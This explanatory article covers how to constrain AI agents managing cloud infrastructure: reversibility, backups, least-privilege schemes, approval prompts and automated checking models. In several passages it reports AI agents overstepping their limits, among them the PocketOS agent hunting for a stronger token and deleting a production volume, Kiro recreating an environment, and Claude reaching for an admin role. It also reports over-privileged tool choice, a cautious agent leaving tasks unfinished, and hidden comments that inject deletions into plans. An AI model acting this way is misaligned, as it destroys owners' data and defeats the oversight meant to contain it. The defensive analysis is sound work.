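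Terraform can update its state file to match outside changes without altering the cloud, but someone still has to correct the declaration. Yang, Guan and colleagues built an agent called NSync that reads the provider's audit log, which records changes made by any route, infers what the engineer wanted, and edits the declaration to match. They tested it on 372 artificial cases of drift in five real projects. Given three attempts, NSync produced a correct edit in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. An earlier version without accumulated experience was right on the first attempt 80% of the time, so NSync's edits need to go through the same pipeline as any others.

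Agents that work directly also tend to leave things behind. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full control of servers and asked them to do 12 repairs and installations. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. The clean-up checks came from just two tasks, neither on a managed cloud service, so the 38.9% is weak evidence about cloud agents in general. A state file would help with part of the problem, because it lists what Terraform has created and what remains to be deleted.

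The photo site's developer can use both methods. The agent can read logs and settings directly with a read-only credential and experiment freely in a sandbox account. In the accounts that matter, only the pipeline's role and an emergency role for people can make changes.

Declarations also don't prevent agents from working against each other. Terraform can lock a state file so that two runs don't change it at once, but the lock doesn't affect direct API calls or declarations that use a different state file. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent tries to delete a server permanently while another tries to delete and rebuild it. If the second agent deletes the server first, the first agent's request fails. That agent retries until the replacement appears, then deletes the replacement. The paper proposes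 a layer between all the tools and the provider's API that would detect such conflicts and tell each agent what the other intends to do. The proposed system, CloudWeaver, is still at an early stage. Until such a layer is available, the simplest precaution is to let only one agent or pipeline change any given resource.

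## Which changes can be undone?

If the agent damages the photo site, the pipeline can apply last week's declaration again. Terraform then recreates the bucket, function, schedule and web route with their earlier settings, but a deleted bucket comes back empty. A deleted web API gets a new random identifier, so links to its old default address stop working.

Grigorev saw this difference after the loss at DataTalks.Club. While AWS looked for a backup, he rebuilt other parts of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform, but the new database he created was empty. The course data returned only when AWS restored a snapshot, a copy of the database as it was at one moment.

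### Three groups of changes

According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if a complete record of it exists, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. By that standard, changes at the photo site fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples at the photo site | What helps afterwards |
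|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent points the web route at the wrong function, publishes a faulty version of the thumbnail function, or sets the nightly job to run every minute. | Applying the previous declaration or code |
| Reversible for a time | The agent deletes a server's disk or a database, and the provider keeps a copy for some days. | Restoring the copy before the period ends |
| Irreversible | The agent deletes photos that have no backup, spends money, prints a key in a public log, serves private photos to strangers, or emails customers. | Only damage control, such as a new key, a refund or an apology |

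Whether a change can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the operation. For example, closing a web route opened by mistake fully fixes the problem only if no stranger has used it to download private photos. The possibility of a refund doesn't make spending reversible, because the refund depends on the seller, as it did for the DN42 operator.

A label on a tool's name is therefore a rough guide at best. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can call through MCP. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft. For 67 of the other 73 tools, the review rated the action as harder to undo. Neither set of ratings is a reliable standard, but many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

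### What keeps a deletion reversible

Several mechanisms can prevent a harmful deletion or make it recoverable. Most are settings that an agent with the right permission can switch off.

| Mechanism | What it does | What would let the agent defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | AWS refuses to delete the database. | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` |
| Retention on removal | AWS keeps backups of a deleted database. | Permission to delete the database, because the request specifies what to keep |
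| Object versioning | Older versions of a deleted photo remain. | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` or control of the bucket's settings |
| Soft delete | A deleted disk stays recoverable for a waiting period. | Control of the retention rules or of the tags they use |
| Staged changes | Nothing happens until someone deploys the changes. | Permission to deploy, or another route to the API |
| Independent backups | Copies survive outside the agent's reach. | A credential for the backup store |

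#### Deletion protection

According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the web console. An agent that creates a database through the API has to enable it explicitly. Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the protection off with one request, without interrupting service. If the protection blocks a deletion that an agent believes is right, the agent may turn it off.

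The administrator can withhold `rds:ModifyDBInstance` to stop the agent from turning off deletion protection, but the agent then can't make ordinary changes, such as resizing the database. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* describes a rule that alerts people when someone turns the protection off. The deletion can follow within seconds, so the alert mainly helps people start recovery sooner. Grigorev turned on protection in both Terraform and AWS, and notes that someone can still remove it from the command line.

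#### Retention on removal

Whoever deletes an AWS database chooses whether AWS takes a final snapshot and whether it keeps the automated backups. Terraform takes both settings from the declaration, and its default is to delete the automated backups. AWS support told Grigorev that the API request had been to delete everything.

Manual snapshots survive the deletion, as do automated backups already copied to another region. Retained automated backups eventually expire, which is why AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot too. An agent with a further permission can delete the retained backups before they expire. The last resort is AWS's support team, which AWS says may be able to recover a database for up to six days after the deletion request.

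#### Object versioning

Deleting a photo from an AWS bucket without versioning is permanent. According to AWS's *DeleteObject*, if versioning is turned on, the same request only adds a delete marker, which hides the photo but leaves its older versions in place. A request permanently deletes a version only if it names that version.

The photo-site agent can therefore have `s3:DeleteObject` for clearing out its test images, provided that another statement protects the older versions:

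```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
    "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration",
    "s3:PutBucketVersioning"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The second action would let the agent set a rule that makes AWS delete objects automatically. The third would let it suspend versioning, which would leave new uploads unprotected. Denying the third action also stops the agent from turning versioning on, so it has to put that setting in its declaration for the pipeline to apply. The pipeline's role should lack `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, or a declaration could make Terraform empty the bucket.

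MFA delete is a stricter option. It allows only the account's root user to remove versions or change versioning, and requires that user to confirm with a separate authentication device, according to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*.

#### Soft delete

When the PocketOS agent deleted the production volume through Railway's API in April 2026, the deletion took effect immediately, although the dashboard gave people 48 hours to reverse the same action. Abdelwahab writes that the API request also triggered deletion of the backup records, so the backups appeared to be gone. Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster. Both the API and the dashboard now wait 48 hours, and Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Railway's *Changelog #0288* mentions a way for customers to skip the wait.

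AWS offers a similar delay through its Recycle Bin, which has covered server disks since November 2025, including disks that AWS deletes when someone terminates a server. Nobody can permanently delete a disk from the bin before its retention period ends. However, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, the bin keeps only resources that match an existing retention rule, and any other deletion is permanent.

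AWS designed Recycle Bin so that ordinary users can delete resources while a separate administrator controls retention and recovery. The agent should have an ordinary user's permissions. AWS (2022) also introduced a lock that stops everyone, including the administrator, from changing a region-wide retention rule.

If a rule protects only disks tagged `production`, a production disk without the tag is unprotected. AWS considers it more reliable to protect everything except resources tagged as unimportant. The exempting tag then needs the same protection from the agent as an owner tag.

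#### Staged changes

Railway's dashboard holds changes in a list until someone deploys them, so a person can review, edit or discard them first. Railway's own agent also stages destructive operations this way. Staging prevents mistakes rather than undoing them, and it works only if the agent can't deploy the changes itself and can't make changes by another route. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's staging by sending its request straight to the API.

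#### Backups under another credential

A backup is safest if the agent's credential can't reach it. AWS offers a locked backup vault with two modes. In governance mode, users with enough permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, the customer has at least three days to remove the lock. After that, neither the root user nor AWS can delete a backup before its retention period ends. Closing the account still destroys the backups after 90 days.

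The lock doesn't keep the data private. AWS notes that someone with the right permission can still share a disk snapshot from a locked vault, so an agent with that permission could expose the photo site's backups even though it couldn't destroy them.

After his loss, Grigorev made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in versioned storage buckets. He also built a nightly test:

1. At 2 a.m., AWS makes its regular automated backup.
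2. At about 3 a.m., a compute function creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another function runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table.
4. If the query works, the function stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays for its storage but not for computing.
5. The process then deletes the previous night's copy.

The daily test shows that the backup can become a working database, and it leaves a recent copy ready to start. However, a row count wouldn't reveal wrong values in the rows. `terraform destroy` can't delete backups that aren't in its state file, but anyone with an administrator's credential for the same AWS account probably could.

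### The cost of waiting

Providers generally charge for the deleted resources they retain. Disks in AWS's Recycle Bin cost as much as disks in use, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), and they count towards the same quotas. If an agent creates a 100-gigabyte disk for a test every hour and deletes it afterwards, a bin with a seven-day retention rule would eventually hold 168 disks, or 16,800 gigabytes. At an illustrative price of $0.08 per gigabyte a month, that costs $1,344 a month, compared with $8 for one disk. The agent might also reach its disk quota and be unable to continue, and nobody could free the space early. A locked backup vault has a similar risk, because a backup set to be kept forever can't be deleted once the grace period ends.

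People can also mistake a pending deletion for a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, described deleting an unused volume through both the command line and the API. Each reported success, but the volume stayed on the list, so meirelon kept trying. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. The success message hadn't mentioned the wait, and the dashboard didn't show volumes that no service was using. The only notice of the pending deletion was an email with a restoration link.

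The volume cost about two cents a month, so the confusion did little harm. An agent could misread the same response and look for a more powerful credential, as the PocketOS agent did. A response such as "queued for deletion, recoverable for 48 hours" would help both people and agents.

### Research on undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting agents act first and checking the results afterwards, because they argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to review the code that will produce it. Their system, GoEX, runs a model's API calls, database operations and file changes, and lets users undo each one where possible.

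For databases, GoEX can hold a change open until the user accepts or cancels it, which guarantees the undo but slows the database down. It can also have the model write a reverse operation, which may be wrong. For API calls without a known reverse, GoEX has the model write one and records whether it worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". That is a poor principle for production data, where one wrong guess can do lasting damage. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email once a short time has passed. For these, GoEX restricts access, for example by letting the model read emails but not send them.

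#### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made undo a condition of acting. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. Two of them detect and diagnose faults and can only read. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them:

1. The repair agent takes a lock that stops the other agents from making changes, and records the current state.
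2. It runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS refuses any command that it can't undo, or replaces it with one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
3. It compares the severity of the fault before and after the repair.
4. If severity hasn't increased, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

STRATUS calculates severity as:

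μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁ to w₃ reflect the importance of each count. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated faults, using GPT-4o. It repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab (69.2%) and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50.0%), compared with 46.2% and 9.2% for the best other agent in each. When limited to one attempt, STRATUS repaired two of the AIOpsLab faults. When it could retry but not undo, it repaired three, because each failed attempt left the system in a worse state for the next.

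The sample is small, but the fall from nine repairs to three is good evidence that undo makes an agent more capable as well as safer. The ITBench result is weaker because, in eight of those problems, STRATUS relied on restarting a component to remove the simulated fault, which might not work with a real one.

The safety guarantee depends on every undo restoring the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, especially when an action affects outside systems. Severity can also rise during a repair. In another of their examples, it rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11, and customers could notice the temporary disruption. The severity measure doesn't capture some kinds of harm. If an agent made the photo site's bucket public, all the machines would stay healthy, and STRATUS would keep the change unless someone had set up an alert for public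 buckets.

*POLAR* (2026) raises a different objection, that people can audit this kind of rollback only after the agent has acted. Before an action runs, the POLAR system works out how to reverse it and rejects it if its reversibility score is too low. Evidence from real operations is scarce for all such systems. A research review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), finds that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

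#### Knowing what there is to undo

An agent can't reliably undo a change without knowing whether it happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of trials under normal conditions, but they also succeeded in only 46.7% of those cases when the confirmation was lost. When the software simply retried, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

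Keeping a local record of requests barely helped, because the record couldn't show whether the service had acted. Idempotency keys prevented every duplicate on the three tasks where the service recognised them, but most services didn't recognise them. Larger commercial models also did worse after a lost confirmation.

At the photo site, a dropped connection could lead the agent to create a second web API. If its undo record listed only the API that AWS had confirmed, a rollback would leave the other in place. The agent should check which web APIs exist before it retries.

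### Can undo replace narrow permissions?

Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy as making every action reversible. If that were possible, an administrator could give an agent broad permissions and reverse whatever went wrong. The STRATUS agent solved more problems when it could safely try several repairs, which shows why reversibility is attractive.

The argument fails for anything irreversible, such as a leaked photo or a sent email. The agent's permissions have to prevent those mistakes.

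It also fails when nobody notices the damage in time. Recovery is possible only if:

d + a < w

Here d is the time until someone notices, a is the time they take to respond, and w is the waiting period. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at six on a Friday evening, the 48-hour waiting period ends on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office, so someone has to read the email with the restoration link during the weekend. On AWS, an alert based on the Recycle Bin's volume-deletion event can arrive too late, because the bin sends that event only when the disk permanently leaves it. An administrator should instead set the alert on the original deletion request in the audit log.

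Less obvious damage can go unnoticed until after much longer recovery periods have ended. Suppose the thumbnail function overwrites each original photo with its thumbnail. The site's pages look normal because they show thumbnails anyway. If the bucket keeps old versions for 30 days and no customer downloads an original for six weeks, the first originals to be overwritten are gone by then. Grigorev's nightly test wouldn't catch a similar error in a database because the number of rows would be right, and by the next night his spare copy would contain the error too.

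Even a timely rollback can destroy other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they erased a colleague's later edit in every case they tried. A method that merged the two sets of changes preserved the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits affected the same line. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added. If the photo site's developer restores last night's copy of the database, customers lose the albums they created today unless someone copies them over first.

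Recovery depends on narrow permissions, because an agent that can delete old versions or change retention rules can remove what's needed to undo a change. The photo site's developer can still grant broader permissions where changes can be undone. The agent can freely manage function versions, schedules and delete markers in the test account, but it shouldn't be able to delete backups, share snapshots or email customers.

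## Who decides what the agent may do, and when must a person approve?

The photo site's developer has to set permissions before the agent starts, but the agent works out its steps as it goes. The developer may therefore write a policy so narrow that it stops the work, or so broad that it doesn't limit the agent much.

Most organisations grant more permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

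The user's request rarely settles what the agent may do, because people seldom list what is off-limits. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of them junk and one a backup of credentials. Three of the agents deleted the backup.

### Ways to set the scope

| Method | How it would work at the photo site | Main weakness |
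|---|---|---|
| By hand | The administrator lists the dozen operations the task needs. | The list becomes wrong if the agent changes its design. |
| From past use | A program reads a month of audit logs and removes permissions that earlier agents never used. | Logs can miss a rare but legitimate need, and they record past mistakes as if they were needs. |
| From the request | A program or a model works out the permissions from the request or from the agent's plan. | A misleading request or plan produces the wrong permissions. |
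| On demand | The agent starts with read access and asks for more as it needs it. | Someone has to judge each request. |

A program can also infer permissions from code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, which does this for compute functions. It looks up the permissions each cloud request in the code requires, groups similar resource names under a shared prefix, and checks the result against the developer's own policy. Such a program could write the role for the photo site's thumbnail function, whose code exists before it runs, but not for the agent, because no code lists the requests the agent will make.

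### Working out permissions from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive permissions from the agent's plan. Their system sits between an agent and services such as Gmail or Slack, which offer permissions in fixed groups:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a list of calls.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of permission groups that allows every call.
3. MiniScope asks the user to approve any group the agent doesn't have yet. The user can allow it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
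4. MiniScope checks each call against the approved groups. If the call passes, MiniScope adds the user's real credential, which the agent never sees.

The solver minimises

Σ cₛxₛ

subject to this condition for every call i:

Σ xₛ ≥ 1, summed over the groups that allow call i

Here xₛ is 1 if the user grants group s and 0 otherwise, and cₛ is the number of operations in the group. Suppose a plan has two calls. One group of four operations allows the first call, another group of four allows the second, and a third group of six allows both. The two smaller groups total eight operations, so the solver picks the group of six. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are each allowed by more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

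Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on about 2,600 model-written requests for ten applications. They also gave five models the same plans and asked them for the minimal permissions. The three commercial models matched MiniScope's solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20% to 34%. When the commercial models erred, they usually granted too much. Newer models would probably do better, but the solver adds only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to use a model for this step.

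The solver also found excess permissions in six real connections between chatbots and other services. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when its advertised features needed 32.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions the agent's plan needs, but the plan may not be what the user wanted. If a hidden instruction adds a deletion to the plan, the solver includes permission to delete, and the user has to notice that permission and refuse it.

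MiniScope's test included only one cloud infrastructure service, Google's storage, with 81 operations and five groups. The groups cover kinds of operation, not individual resources, so MiniScope could let the photo-site agent create buckets but couldn't limit it to `agent-photo-uploads`. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending MiniScope with cloud-style permissions for individual resources, but warn that users might get so many detailed requests that they approve them without reading them.

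A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. AWS can start the nightly job through EventBridge Scheduler, which requires `scheduler:CreateSchedule`, or through the older EventBridge rules, which require `events:PutRule`. Either set is enough, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines such cases and points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solver's answer is unique. The solver counts operations, so it gives reading and deleting the same weight. An administrator would have to decide which alternative is safer.

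*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a narrower method, PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations and their values from the user's words. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt can contain requests for more than the user intended.

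### Permissions that cost more the longer an agent holds them

The MCP standard recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more when needed. The elastic scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose adds a price to each request:

- **Baseline.** The agent always has a few permissions, such as reading settings in the photo site's test account.
- **Envelope.** The owner sets the most that the agent may request without a change of policy.
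- **Ceiling.** The organisation forbids certain combinations, whatever the agent can afford. One example is a session that combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out.
- **Lease.** Each extra permission expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- **Budget.** Extra permissions use up a budget that refills over time. At zero, the agent loses all of them.

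The cost per minute is:

ρ = s × Σ hw

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s = 1/(1 − φ) depends on φ, the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. For a combination of three elements, s is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are, and the issuer refuses the third element.

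If the photo-site agent has read strangers' comments, and its write permissions count as a way to send data out, s is 3. Holding four write permissions at once would then use 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 units a minute. With the paper's illustrative budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute, the agent would lose them after about 19 minutes. Holding each permission for five minutes in turn would use 180 units in total, not counting the surcharge for repeated requests. An agent that tries to conserve its budget therefore has a reason to give permissions back.

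The paper is a proposal with no experiment, but it simulates a coding agent on GitHub, using numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanism. Fixing a build uses 93 units if the agent takes write access late and releases it early, compared with 240 if it holds read and write access for 20 minutes. In a simulated attack, the ceiling stops the agent from publishing private code, but the agent still gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out.

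The scheme would need additions for cloud provisioning. It counts how long an agent could create servers, not how many it creates, and the servers remain after the lease ends. It also assumes that every route to the cloud goes through the component that issues permissions, so a stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass it. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend forbidding actions that can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

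### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

A later experiment tested one part of this idea: whether agents choose weaker tools if they know how powerful each one is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first call but worked on the second, so the agent never needed a powerful tool.

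The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels showing each tool's power | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the model's choice of a powerful tool until it had tried each ordinary tool once. The instruction worked better, probably because it also included advice to retry at the same level.

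Errors from ordinary tools caused most of the premature use of powerful ones. A smaller Qwen model used a powerful tool in 6.1% of tasks when nothing failed, but chose one too early in 63.4% of tasks when the ordinary tools returned errors. The administrator of the photo site's account can therefore expect an agent to look for broader permissions after an access-denied message or a timeout.

In the 56 infrastructure tasks, labels reduced the average rate of early use across the eight models from 30% to 18%. This is the closest test to cloud provisioning among these studies, but the tools were simulated and nobody enforced a limit. None of the studies measured a method for setting permissions on an agent that creates real cloud resources.

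The models in this experiment are no longer the newest. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, substantially overused privilege on FORTIS, a separate benchmark.

#### What limits cost in usefulness

A cautious agent can also leave work unfinished. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The least-privilege instruction raised completion to 32.0%. An agent with narrow permissions should therefore have instructions for handling a refusal, including when to retry and whom to ask.

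Wider access doesn't always make an agent more accurate. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks in simulations of a data hall's cooling system and a power grid. Their agent started with the information and tools that similar tasks had needed, and got the full set only if it judged that its first attempt had failed. On the cooling tasks, its accuracy was 0.715, compared with 0.652 for an agent that had the full set from the start. On the power grid tasks, the agent with the full set from the start was the most accurate. The study varied information and tools, not credentials, so it is only indirect evidence about permissions.

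*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by the attacks they stop and also by false refusals, delay and the burden on users. At the photo site, the administrator could count the requests that AWS refuses and the developer then allows. Several a day would suggest that the policy is too narrow.

### A model may propose permissions but shouldn't grant them

A model can usefully draft a policy, since it has the plan and can list the operations. But if it can also apply the policy, it can widen its own limits whenever it treats them as an obstacle. A hidden comment that leads the model to open a second web route will also lead it to conclude that the task requires permission to do so.

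Models also request more access than they need when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it. Alsaid and colleagues found unlimited permission grants in Terraform files that a model had repaired.

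The administrator should set a ceiling on permissions, and the agent should receive only the permissions the model proposes that fall within it. On AWS, the program around the model can enforce this by attaching the proposal as a session policy, as long as the model can't access the program's own credentials. Even if the proposal includes every permission, the agent gets only what its role allows. If the proposal omits a permission the task needs, the task stops and the model can submit a new one.

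The timing of the proposal also matters. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) predicts the permissions for a task before the agent has read any files or tool results, and a separate program turns the prediction into a ceiling. The agent would read a hidden comment in the photo site's code too late for it to affect the ceiling. But the prediction also can't account for what the agent learns from the code, so some legitimate tasks will need a second request.

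Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a ceiling for each job role, a model that classifies the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. A mistake by the classifier then can't override the ceiling or the list.

### The Kiro outage

Requests beyond the ceiling have to go to a person, and that person's permissions can matter a great deal, as an AWS outage in December 2025 shows. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

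Amazon said the interruption was brief, affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It blamed user error rather than AI, writing that a misconfigured role caused the problem and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. According to The Decoder, the region was one of two in mainland China, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

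Amazon and the newspaper agree that a service failed in December while an AI tool was in use, but they disagree about the cause. Amazon acknowledges that the permissions were too broad. Its statement doesn't give a duration or describe what Kiro did, so it doesn't contradict the reported 13-hour duration or the reported deletion. Amazon does reject the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

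Both explanations can be true. A narrower role would have stopped the deletion, whoever requested it. But the broad role only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times report is accurate, the agent chose this drastic repair, which an engineer might have questioned.

Amazon also told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action. Amazon didn't say in its public statement whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which adds a reviewer who didn't start the task.

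The dispute continued in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the tools didn't cause it. Neither account provides the figures needed to tell whether AI tools make such incidents more common.

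### Which actions need approval

A person should approve actions that are irreversible, costly or public, or that can change who has access. Most steps in the photo-site task involve none of these, so the policy can allow or deny them without human review.

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create the bucket, function and nightly job in the test account, with the prepared roles | The policy alone | They cost little, and the developer can delete them. |
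| Open the web route to the internet | The developer | Nobody can retrieve photos that strangers have downloaded. |
| Rent a server, or raise the estimated cost above $20 a month | The developer | A refund depends on the seller. |
| Create a role, or attach one that isn't on the list | The administrator | The role could have more authority than the agent. |
| Change the live site | A colleague who reviews the plan | Customers depend on it. |
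| Delete backups or old versions of photos | The administrator, without the agent | Nobody can restore them afterwards. |

Approval, like staging changes, works only if the agent can't bypass it, so the pipeline or credential broker should hold the permission to make the change. Once a person approves a request, the pipeline or broker must carry out exactly the request that the person saw, as Terraform does when it applies a saved plan.

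Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend building the approval message from facts that the issuing program holds, because an injected instruction can shape the agent's own explanation. For the web route, the message might read: "Open GET /thumb to the public internet. It can serve 40 sample pictures from agent-photo-uploads. Test account, expires 12 December." If the number were 40,000 instead of 40, the developer would have a reason to refuse.

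Combining requests also makes an attack easier for the owner to notice. In the simulated attack on GitHub, the owner receives one request for 22 private repositories while the agent is supposed to be summarising public issues, which looks far more suspicious than 22 separate prompts for one repository each. The request expires after 30 minutes, so silence does not count as approval.

### How carefully people check

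Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual, so these rates may not apply to a developer's real database. The decline over a session still suggests that each extra prompt makes people less likely to stop a dangerous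 command later.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

People seem to review plans more carefully. When Claude presented plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Some of those users probably disliked the design rather than worrying about safety, but they had at least read the plan. The photo site's developer would do better to approve one plan with four resources than to answer a separate prompt for each of a dozen API calls.

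### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model replaces most of the prompts:

1. Harmless operations, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project.
2. For anything else, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it chooses to block, it looks at the action again and reasons more carefully.
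4. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Omitting the explanations prevents them from leading to a bad decision, and omitting the results keeps out most text from third parties. The model's rules cover cloud actions such as mass deletion of stored data, changes to shared resources, and searches for other credentials after a login error. The PocketOS agent found its token through such a search.

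| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |

The first three results are from March and the last is from August, but the tests used different actions, so the numbers don't show whether auto mode improved. The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 examples.

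In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Similarly, it might take a request to tidy the photo site's test account as permission to delete a colleague's bucket.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

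Anthropic sells the agent and designed these tests, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure rather than rely on auto mode alone. In the photo site's test account, a checking model could replace routine approval prompts, and the provider's policy would still block any action outside the agent's permissions that the model missed.

### Official guidance

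Little of the official guidance is binding on a private company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege as control AC-6 in its security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their information systems, but for other organisations it is advice unless a contract requires it. AC-6 covers users and programs acting for them, so it applies to agents, but it gives no method for predicting what an agent will need. *Permission Denied* (2026), which presents a way to measure how enforced restrictions affect coding agents' success and cost, bases its privilege limits on AC-6 without claiming that they satisfy it.

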